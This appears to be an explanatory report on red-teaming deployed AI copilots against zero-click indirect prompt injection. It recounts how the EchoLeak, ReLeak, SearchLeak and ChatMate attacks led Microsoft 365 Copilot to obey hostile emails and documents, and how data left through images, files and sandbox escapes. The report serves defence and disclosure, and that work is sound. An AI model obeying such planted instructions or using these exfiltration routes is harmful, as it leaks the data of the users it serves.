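# Continuous red-teaming of deployed AI copilots for zero-click prompt injection

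## What is a zero-click injection, and why are copilots open to it?

A copilot is an AI assistant built into work software that can read a user's email, files and chats and sometimes act on them. Examples are Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and Gemini in Google Workspace, which works with Gmail and Docs. Strangers can send the user email and share documents, so some of what a copilot reads was written by people the user doesn't know. In a zero-click prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into such a message or file, the copilot follows them as if they came from the user, and the user's data leaks without the user ever opening the item. Microsoft, Google and outside researchers look for these flaws by attacking the products themselves, and continue to do so after release.

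### How a copilot answers a request

A copilot is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model doesn't contain a particular user's emails, so ordinary software around it has to find the relevant material for each request. According to Microsoft's architecture guide to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user first types a request in an app. Copilot then searches the user's data through Microsoft Graph, the interface to what an organisation keeps in Microsoft 365, and adds what it finds to the request. It sends this enlarged prompt to the model, which writes a response.

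Microsoft calls the search step grounding. According to its help page, the material can come from emails, files, chats, meetings, the web or anything the user attaches. The response then goes through more processing before the user sees it, which Microsoft describes as further calls to Graph, checks for security, compliance and privacy, and "command generation". In copilots that can act, the model may also call a tool, for instance to search a mailbox or create a calendar entry. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

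Copilot can access only data that the signed-in user has permission to read. This stops an employee from using Copilot to read a colleague's private files. The restriction does little against a hostile email, because the email is in the user's own mailbox and the user has permission to read the secrets the attacker wants.

### Why the model mistakes content for instructions

When someone asks a copilot to summarise a web page, the software combines the request and the page's text into a single input for the model, as Microsoft explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. If an attacker wrote the page, that input includes the attacker's text.

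Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the comparison is falsely reassuring because a language model has no separate slots for commands and data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all its input. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

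Developers label parts of the input, for example as user text or tool output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation, based on probes that measure from a model's internal state which source it attributes text to. Text that sounded like a user registered as user text even when it was labeled as tool output. The degree of confusion, measured before the model had generated any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed. On this account, the failure begins when the model reads the text, before it selects an action.

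It is less clear whether the problem is permanent. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. ASIDE leaves the embedding *x* of an instruction token unchanged but replaces that of a data token with *Rx*, where *R* is a rotation. The same word therefore has a different embedding depending on whether it arrives as an instruction or as data, while the distances between data tokens stay the same. After training with this change, models separated instructions from data substantially better, with no loss of performance, and resisted more of the attacks in standard benchmarks. These results don't guarantee protection, and they don't show how the method would fare against an attacker who studies it. Developers of current products have to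 plan for failure. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises them to assume that injection will happen and that some attacks will succeed.

### Indirect, and without a click

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to push the model past its rules. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who places instructions in content that the assistant will read while working for someone else. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Email, shared documents, web pages and tool output can all carry such instructions, as can images and audio if the model accepts them. A plain text file is enough, so the item need not contain anything an ordinary virus scanner would recognise.

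A zero-click attack works without the victim acting on the malicious item. The victim does not open the message, follow a link or approve a permission, but may well be using the copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three such attacks against Microsoft 365 Copilot. An ordinary request to the assistant was enough to trigger the leak, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). Microsoft's testers use the term in much the same way in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which describes zero-click chains as having "no human interaction beyond the initial agent invocation". Some attacks may not need even that invocation. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that an injection may work without any direct input from the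 user.

This usage is looser than the formal terms of CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* lists the three values CVSS allows. "None" means that no human other than the attacker takes part, "passive" covers limited, involuntary contact between the user and the attacker's payload, and "active" covers specific, conscious steps by the user. An employee who asks for a summary, and so causes the copilot to read a hostile email, arguably fits "passive" better than "none". The sender of a zero-click email therefore usually cannot choose when the attack happens and has to wait for a request that brings the email up, though the wait may be short if the user consults the copilot every morning.

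A one-click attack requires the victim to act on something the attacker supplies, typically by following a link. SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026, was a one-click attack. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, while its CVSS score of 6.5 out of 10 reflected the single click required. Training staff to distrust links gives some protection against attacks like SearchLeak, but none against an injection in an email that nobody opens.

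### An invented case

Suppose a buyer at a furniture company receives an email that appears to come from a supplier. She leaves it unread. On Friday she asks her copilot to summarise her week.

The attack begins with *entry*, when the email reaches the buyer's mailbox. Most of the email is about deliveries, but some of its text is addressed to the copilot. The next stage is *retrieval*, in which the copilot searches for the week's messages and finds this one along with the genuine ones. If the buyer had asked about something else, the search might have missed the email, and the attack would have stopped there. In the *obedience* stage, the model reads her request and all the messages as one text and follows the attacker's instructions as well as hers.

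Those instructions concern the prices a rival supplier has offered. The attacker cannot see these prices, but the copilot has *access* to them through the buyer's permissions, so it finds them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, arguing that the classical version of the flaw has a fix and theirs does not.

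The attacker still has to get the prices out, and the method determines whether the attack is zero-click. Microsoft describes several methods that researchers have demonstrated. If the copilot's answer contains an image stored on the attacker's server, the buyer's browser may request the image automatically, and that request can carry the data. If the answer contains a link, the data leaves only when she clicks it. A tool that can write to a public place may leak data directly. Even a tool that sends no text can leak information, one bit at a time, if an outsider can observe whether the copilot called it. In the invented case, the attacker uses an image, and the buyer reads a reasonable summary of her week without noticing anything.

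An injection path is the whole route from the email to the leak. The attack needs every stage to work, so a defence can stop it at any stage. A model can therefore obey a stranger's email without doing any damage.

### When an injection counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft distinguishes prompt injections from vulnerabilities. It reasons that any text in the prompt is there to influence the output, and that in many cases this influence does the user no harm. An email that makes a copilot answer in rhyme is a successful injection, but it is a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend.

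Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems covers prompt injections that let an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. Such an injection is Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important if it needs one or more clicks. These grades are guidelines, and Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may be why the one-click SearchLeak was rated critical.

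The line is hard to draw in places. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Permiso used text in an email to alter Copilot's summaries, which could let an attacker insert a false security alert. No data leaves at that point, but the user may act on the alert. One of the researchers remarked that a warning in the assistant's window is more persuasive than the same words in a stranger's email. System prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model, are also hard to place. The severity classification doesn't count extracting one as a vulnerability, but Microsoft's red team found that many of its highest-impact attacks on AI agents depended on first getting the system to reveal details of its design or capabilities.

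An injection can also change category while the model stays the same. If a copilot follows instructions in hostile emails but can't send anything out, its maker may reasonably judge the problem minor. If the maker later adds a feature that loads images or writes to shared files, the same behavior may complete an injection path.

### Defences that reduce the odds and defences that forbid

Microsoft divides its defences into two kinds. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but not impossible; examples are a classifier that scans incoming text for injections and a model trained to ignore them. A deterministic defence is a rule in ordinary software that blocks a given action whatever the model outputs, such as a refusal to load images from unapproved servers. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available, but nobody yet knows how to detect injections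 deterministically, so protection at the obedience stage relies heavily on probabilistic ones. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 hostile emails still lets one through, and attackers can easily send more. The same filter will sometimes block a legitimate request. Deterministic rules have a narrower weakness, which is that each protects only against the action it covers, so a rule about images does not block links.

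### Why one test before release is not enough

Red-teaming means making authorised attacks on one's own or a client's system to find its flaws. Gavish writes that specialist teams at Google attack Workspace while posing as realistic users, and that automated systems generate and revise attacks at a scale people could not manage. He describes indirect prompt injection as a problem one does not "solve" and move on from.

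A copilot can change after it is tested. Its maker can replace or retrain the model without changing anything the user sees, and Microsoft states that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, its web-based assistant, may use several models to generate a response. A pre-release test result describes only the models, filters and instructions in place on the day of the test.

Copilots' features also change. In April 2025, Microsoft's red team published a list of the ways AI agents fail. The team added seven categories about a year later, partly because agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products, and because use of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, had spread. In 2025 alone, researchers and vendors published 99 CVEs, the public identifiers for disclosed software flaws, for software related to that protocol. Each new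 connection could give an attacker a way to get instructions in or data out. The team also warns that testing the model by itself will miss several of the new failures, which appear only when testers run complete tasks through the whole system.

The red team based its first list of predicted failures largely on interviews and forecasts. A year of attacks on deployed systems confirmed some predictions, disproved others and revealed unforeseen failures. Injection through outside content remained the most reliable way to attack them. Attackers also learn, and because they can phrase an instruction in endless ways, a filter that recognises last year's wording may miss new wording. Simonovich's three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot came a year after EchoLeak, a zero-click flaw in the same product.

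## What did the published zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal?

EchoLeak, published in June 2025, and the three ReLeak attacks, published in December 2026, all began with an email that the victim did not open. The same team found all four, first as Aim Labs at the security company Aim Security and then as Cato AI Labs, after Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025. Between the two disclosures, other researchers published SearchLeak, which needed a click, and ChatMate, which needed the victim to ask about a hostile document.

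### EchoLeak

Aim Labs found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the team's account. The attacker only had to send the victim an email, from any address. If the victim later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email, Copilot followed the instructions in it and put confidential material into an answer that made the victim's browser send it to the attacker. Anything in the model's input could leak, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph. The search step gave limited protection because the team could get its email retrieved for questions on a range of subjects. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

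Microsoft had several defences in place, and each one failed:

- **The injection classifier** should have stopped the email before it reached the model. The instructions in the email could pass for instructions to its human reader, which Ravia says makes such text inherently hard to detect. He adds that developers lack good collections of real injections on which to train a classifier.
- **Link redaction** removes links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers. The filter recognised some ways of writing a link and missed others.
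- **Image loading** had the same gap, with worse consequences, since a browser fetches an image without waiting for a click.
- **The content security policy** is a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images on Copilot's page. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft service that could relay the request was.

Copilot also normally lists its sources, but the attacker could keep the email off that list. In *EchoLeak*, a later case study based only on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) observe that the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image.

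Only the classifier was a probabilistic defence. Link redaction and the content security policy were deterministic and worked as written, but their rules were incomplete. The redaction rules missed some forms of link, and the policy trusted a service without accounting for everything that service could do. A tester who checked that Copilot removed an ordinary outside link, or that the browser refused an image from an unknown server, would have recorded a pass.

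The team's first complete attack route required the victim to click a link. A later one required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, and the final one required neither, making it a zero-click attack. Had the researchers stopped at the first route, they would have reported a one-click flaw, which Microsoft might have rated less severe.

Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its research. The full fix came 90 to 150 days after the January report, depending on the exact dates. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* puts the delay at around five months, which is closer to the time between report and publication. According to heise online, Microsoft called the flaw critical and said nobody had exploited it. heise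 online also reports that Microsoft published the advisory only for transparency, since it had fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. A spokesperson promised "additional in-depth defenses".

Ravia calls the underlying failure an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He defends the new term by analogy with the buffer overflow, an old family of flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had identified one variant, the stack overflow, they could build a specific protection against it. Similarly, a defence against scope violations could check whether text from outside the organisation is steering the model towards data from inside it, rather than whether an email sounds like an attack. Aim developed a product to do this, so it had a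 commercial reason to promote the idea. Reddy and Gujral suggest a blunter rule, under which Copilot would by default exclude outside email from answers about internal projects. They accept that Copilot would then miss some relevant information. For example, the buyer in the furniture company would get a summary of her week that left out her suppliers' emails.

The paper also includes a table that matches eight possible defences to parts of the attack. It predicts that four of them would prevent a zero-click leak: lists of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a proxy that accepts only signed image requests, and human approval for outside content. These predictions are based on reasoning. One sentence in the paper refers to "our tests", but the paper says elsewhere that no experiments were run. The table also rates separating inside and outside content as insufficient against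 a zero-click leak, but the text says that keeping outside email away from internal questions would defeat EchoLeak by design. The table is more plausible on defences that restrict how data leaves the system, because a strict rule there can block a leak even after the model has obeyed the attacker. Such a rule has to be very strict, since EchoLeak worked even though Copilot already had a list of permitted addresses.

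Aim described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Ravia's fuller statement makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point a chatbot at the malicious item or tightly limited what could leak. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak*, from a rival security company, objects that researchers had disclosed this attack path almost a year earlier and that the same techniques still worked. If Zenity is right, Microsoft had public warning of the general route well before Aim's report, even if no earlier attack had worked without some action by the victim.

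### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

CVSS turns a few judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, shows 9.3 (critical) at the top and 7.5 (high) further down, and lists the judgements behind the lower score. An attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without special conditions, an account or any user interaction. The flaw exposes data completely but does not let the attacker alter data or interrupt the service. Its "scope" is unchanged, meaning that the damage doesn't spread from the flawed component to one under a different security authority.

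Version 3.1 of CVSS, which produced the 7.5, adds a figure for how easy the flaw is to exploit to a figure for its impact and rounds up to one decimal place. If the scope changes, the formula gives more weight to impact and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The standard formula gives these results for EchoLeak:

| Assessor's judgement | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged, data exposed | 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.48 | 7.5 |
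| Scope changed, data exposed | 1.08 × (3.89 + 3.99) = 8.51 | 8.6 |
| Scope changed, data exposed, slight power to alter data | 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) = 9.29 | 9.3 |

(The figures in the sums are rounded.)

The last row reproduces the higher score exactly, so the two scores probably reflect different views of where Copilot's boundary lies and whether altering its answer counts as altering data. Both scores fit the same account of the attack. An assessor who treats Copilot and the user's mailbox as one Microsoft service will mark the scope as unchanged, while one who treats the mailbox as a separate system that the attack used Copilot to open will mark it as changed.

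SearchLeak also has two scores, for a different reason. Microsoft's 6.5 reflects the click the attack needs, but the US National Vulnerability Database assumed that no interaction was needed and gave it 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. That matches the lower of EchoLeak's two scores, which would also fall to 6.5 if the rating assumed user interaction. Readers therefore need the description as well as the score to tell whether a flaw is zero-click.

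### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich published ReLeak, a set of three attacks, for Cato AI Labs. Each starts as EchoLeak did: Copilot finds an unread email and follows the instructions in it while answering an ordinary request. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection failed to block any of the three. The attacks differ in how they extract the data.

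In the first (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot placed confidential data in the address of an image. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server. This closely resembles EchoLeak, which also relayed the request through a Microsoft service.

The second attack (CVE-2026-124132) exploited Copilot's ability to save Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents. The researchers got it to save one containing a link that held confidential data, which leaked when Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file. The user did not have to open the document, and the leak could happen after the conversation had ended. A tester watching only Copilot's answer and the user's browser would have missed it.

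The third attack (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs Python programs to do calculations or process files. These programs run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that is supposed to have no outside network access. Cato's researchers bypassed this restriction and sent data directly to an external server. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the block on outbound traffic was a documented feature of the sandbox. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6.

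Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, according to Faisal. Microsoft fixed the code-interpreter flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. AIAIAI.FYI, which draws on reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, gives the same three dates. The fixes therefore took 28 to 50 days for the code-interpreter flaw, 83 to 105 for the file flaw and 87 to 109 for the image flaw. These are ranges because Faisal does not say on which day Cato reported each flaw.

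Microsoft therefore closed the most direct route for data to leave first, and much faster than it had fixed EchoLeak. The other two fixes took about as long as the EchoLeak fix did on the shortest reading of its dates. That record is mixed for a company that had dealt with a similar image flaw the year before, although repairs to image loading or file processing may be slow because so many legitimate features depend on both. Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers, and its advisory said customers did not need to do anything. Cato knew of no exploitation. When Faisal wrote, two of the three CVE records were still only reserved, so the public could not yet compare Microsoft's full assessments of the three flaws.

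Cato used AI agents to find weaknesses in Copilot and refine its attacks, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), a Brazilian summary of BleepingComputer's report. The team had also compromised Copilot once before, so it had a good idea of which defences it needed to bypass.

### SearchLeak and ChatMate

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) began with a link to a real microsoft.com address, which even a cautious user would have found hard to distrust. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) says ordinary anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag it. One click could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes.

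Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search. One, specific to AI, let text in a web address enter Copilot as a prompt. The other two were familiar types of web flaw. A timing-dependent HTML injection let the attacker's content into the page, and a server-side request forgery made a server send a request on the attacker's behalf. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, identifies Bing as the route by which data left. Microsoft applied a fix on its servers in early June 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, and Varonis published its findings on 15 June.

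ChatMate (CVE-2026-32193) let an attacker keep querying a victim's Copilot session. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), from Rubrik Zero Labs, describes an attack that began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The document caused Copilot to run code that escaped the sandbox and opened a channel back to the attacker. The attacker could then type prompts into the session, read the full answers and decide what to ask next, which Lahav calls "remote prompt execution". In EchoLeak, by contrast, the attacker had to guess what would be worth stealing when writing the email. Lahav acknowledges that an earlier Varonis attack, Reprompt, used a closely related loop in which each instruction depended on the previous response.

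Two controls failed in ChatMate. Copilot's safety layer is meant to block code that appears to probe its surroundings, but it relied on the code's apparent purpose, which the researchers could disguise. The sandbox then failed to contain the code. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, traces the central flaw to Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's system for running software in isolated containers. The flaw was a path traversal, a long-known type of error that lets a program reach files outside the folder it should stay in. SiliconANGLE likewise reports that the escape reached backend infrastructure in Azure. Testing the language model alone could not have found the sandbox escape, no matter how many prompts were used.

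Microsoft paid a $48,000 bounty and patched the flaw in June 2026, and the researchers presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026) dates the CVE record to 5 June. The flaw's score of 8.8 is the highest of the 2026 attacks discussed here, even though the victim has to ask about the malicious document. That requirement puts ChatMate outside the usual meaning of zero-click, though the difference is slight for someone whose job is to read documents from strangers.

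### The attacks compared

| Attack | Entry | User action needed | Control that failed | Exit | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Unread email | An ordinary request to Copilot | Injection classifier, link and image redaction, content security policy | Loaded image, relayed by a Microsoft service | 90–150 days |
| ReLeak, image | Unread email | An ordinary request to Copilot | Injection protections, control of image requests | Loaded image, relayed by Bing | 87–109 days |
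| ReLeak, file | Unread email | An ordinary request to Copilot | Injection protections, control of links in generated files | Generated file, accessed by background processing | 83–105 days |
| ReLeak, code | Unread email | An ordinary request to Copilot | Injection protections, network block on the sandbox | Direct connection from the code sandbox | 28–50 days |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft address | One click | Separation of web address from prompt, page and server-request checks | Request through Bing | Fixed early June 2026; report date not established |
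| ChatMate | Document | A question about the document | Code safety layer, sandbox isolation | Interactive channel from the escaped sandbox | Fixed June 2026; report date not established |

From EchoLeak to ReLeak, attacks entered Copilot the same way, but the number of ways to get data out grew. Faisal points out that as Copilot gained the ability to show images, write files and run code, each ability became another way for data to leave. A code interpreter becomes dangerous when the same assistant also reads email from strangers, and a team that tests the interpreter separately from the mailbox may miss that risk. Reddy and Gujral had advised developers in 2025 to treat every new data source or feature as a new attack surface and to test it before and after release.

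A second pattern is that similar flaws were reported after Microsoft's fixes. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, which sent data out through Bing, in early June 2026, but Cato's reports from late July onwards included another leak through Bing. Microsoft also patched ChatMate's escape from the code sandbox in June, and by 20 August Cato had reported a different way for sandboxed code to reach the network. These were separate flaws with separate CVE numbers, so the earlier fixes may have worked as intended. But they did not fulfil the broader promise that Bing would not carry a user's data to strangers and that sandboxed code would have no network access. Replaying an old attack after a fix shows only whether that attack still works, so testers also have to look for other ways to break the same promise.

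Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) lists three other critical flaws that could disclose information from Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat in the Edge browser. Microsoft published them on 7 May 2026, after fixing them in the cloud, as part of an effort to be more open about flaws that customers don't have to patch. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in August Microsoft fixed another flaw, found by Varonis, in which a crafted link could extract data. The named attacks are those their discoverers chose to publicise, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of flaw occurs.

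A year after EchoLeak, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". The evidence supports this most clearly at the point of entry, where an unread email could still direct Copilot and the injection protections stopped none of the three attacks. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft's defences as a whole, because successful attacks are published and failed ones generally are not, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder Cato had to work the second time. Two of ReLeak's three exits also differed from EchoLeak's. Microsoft's earlier repairs may have pushed the researchers towards new routes, or the researchers may have examined features they had not tried before. Cato also sells AI security products, so it benefits from a negative assessment.

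Microsoft fixed all the named flaws before their discoverers published the details. It made the fixes on its own servers, so all customers received them without installing anything. But this also left no patch to inspect, so an outsider who wants to check whether a flaw is really fixed has to attack the live product again.

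## Who tests a deployed copilot, and how is the work organised?

Outside security companies found EchoLeak, ReLeak, SearchLeak and ChatMate. Vendors also employ their own red teams and pay independent researchers for reports, and customers can do some testing themselves. These groups tend to find different flaws because they see different parts of the product and work under different rules.

### Google's four sources of findings

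For Gemini in Workspace, Gavish lists four sources of injection findings: human red-teamers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers who report through a reward programme, and attacks that others have published.

Human red-teamers are well suited to attacks that depend on what a user would plausibly ask and which features the request would combine. For example, a red-teamer posing as a recruiter knows that recruiters ask for summaries of strangers' CVs, and can look for the harm a hostile CV could do in that job. But people are slow and can try only a small part of the possible combinations.

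Automated red-teaming lets Google check its controls against far more edge cases. It suits finding flaws like the link-filter gap that EchoLeak exploited, because a program can try every known way of writing a link and repeat all the tests after each change to the product.

Outside researchers don't share the staff's assumptions about how the product should work. Google pays them through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program and invites some to live hacking events, where they can attack features before release. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, its first event devoted to AI, in Tokyo in April 2025, drew more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000 in rewards. A later event in Mexico City, which also covered Android and cloud products, drew 107 reports and paid $566,000. Both report counts include every kind of flaw, so it is unknown how many of the reports described injection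 paths.

Google's staff also follow social media, blogs and press releases for published attacks and try to reproduce them on Google's own products. This helps them find weaknesses that several vendors share, with little effort. For example, if a rival's copilot leaks data through images, Google's might too. However, attackers can read the same publications.

Findings from all four sources go into one internal vulnerability catalogue. Gavish does not say how many findings came from each source, so outsiders cannot tell which source finds the most flaws or the most serious ones.

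### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018. At first the team looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Copilots made up 15% of these products, AI-powered apps and features 45%, models 24% and plugins 16%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The team had therefore tested roughly 15 copilots before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

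Testers begin an operation by asking what the system can do and where people use it. They then choose the possible harms that would matter most and work backwards to the routes an attacker could take to cause them.

Many operations attack the complete product, including its filters, databases and cloud services. In one, the testers combined reconnaissance, handwritten indirect injections and code execution to extract private user data. In another, a video-processing application had an outdated component that allowed server-side request forgery, the same class of flaw that Varonis later used in SearchLeak. The red team only identifies risks. Fixing them depends on product teams, which also have features to ship.

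As the number of AI products grew, fully manual testing became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates variations of an attack, sends them to a system and scores the responses. Because a model's answers vary, the team also needs repeated runs to estimate how often an attack works. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to set priorities, design attacks that cross several components and judge results that require specialist knowledge.

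The team then spent a year attacking deployed agents. Microsoft reports that human approval was the safeguard the team defeated most consistently. Testers exploited the fatigue of users who face too many consent requests, or split an action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. Several operations produced complete zero-click chains that ended in stolen data or access to further systems, the same kind of path that Aim and Cato found. Microsoft did not name the products, so outsiders cannot check whether Microsoft 365 Copilot was among them, or whether the team already knew of any flaw that others later published.

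### Which injection reports earn a reward

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws privately. Microsoft has offered two for its copilots. The *Copilot Bounty Program* is ongoing and covers the consumer assistant, which people use with personal accounts. The one for Microsoft 365 Copilot ran only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and Microsoft restricted it to participants in Zero Day Quest, its live hacking event.

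A broader rule partly fills the gap. Since December 2025, under Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), any critical flaw with a direct and demonstrable impact on a Microsoft online service can earn an award, even if Microsoft didn't write the code. New services are covered from the day of release. Given Microsoft's severity guidelines, a zero-click leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot should qualify at any time of year. A one-click leak might not, because it is normally rated only Important.

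Microsoft advertises awards of $250 to $30,000 for both Copilot bounties, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. Neither price list has a row for prompt injection. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot list, a critical flaw that disclosed information earned at most $8,000, while one that let an attacker inject code earned up to $30,000. This gave researchers a reason to examine the code interpreter before the mailbox, although stealing a mailbox can do as much damage. Microsoft can pay more than the listed amounts, and the award for ChatMate was $48,000.

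In October 2025, Google combined its rewards for AI flaws into a single programme, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of injections that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives a lower maximum, probably because the $30,000 figure includes bonuses. Google paid more than $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

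OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers third-party injections, including those that make an agent leak the user's sensitive information. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. This rule spares OpenAI's reviewers from investigating attacks that succeeded only by chance, but it also excludes some dangerous ones. If an injection works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it once on each of ten users has about a 65% chance of at least one success.

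OpenAI's bug bounty for abuse and safety risks pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and covers connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. The maximum for OpenAI's separate bounty for conventional security flaws rose to nearly $172,000 in November 2026, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other, so how an injection is classified can greatly affect the finder's reward.

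Anthropic's rules are the least clear on whether prompt injection is in scope. Its public policy, adopted in May 2026, covers flaws in infrastructure and code and excludes "model content and responses". The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, which could fit either category. Researchers must apply to join a second scheme, the Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

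In one case, the researcher Aonan Guan hid instructions in text on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and got coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to leak credentials. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid him $100 and added a warning to its documentation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic's current policy sets a $100 award for reports that lead only to a documentation change, which may explain the sum. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500. None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory. This omission matters more for these tools than for Microsoft 365 Copilot, because some customers keep running old versions.

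| Programme | Injection reports that qualify | Reports that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Injections that cause a harmful action or send out a user's data | Complaints about the content of answers, which go through the feedback button in the product |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Injections of at least Moderate severity that affect another user's security | Injections that affect only the attacker; leaks of the system prompt; publicly known flaws |
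| Microsoft 365 Copilot (February–March 2026) | The same, but of at least Important severity | The same, and flaws in badly designed agents that users built |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time and causes harm or a leak | Jailbreaks, in which users push the model past its own rules |
| Anthropic public bounty | Not specified | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model |

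Microsoft also excludes from its bounties types of flaw for which it is already "actively investigating broad mitigations", so that it doesn't pay repeatedly for one known weakness. Anthropic similarly pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Microsoft's rule also weakens the incentive to look for variants, and in 2026 researchers found new leaks through Bing and the code sandbox soon after Microsoft had fixed earlier ones.

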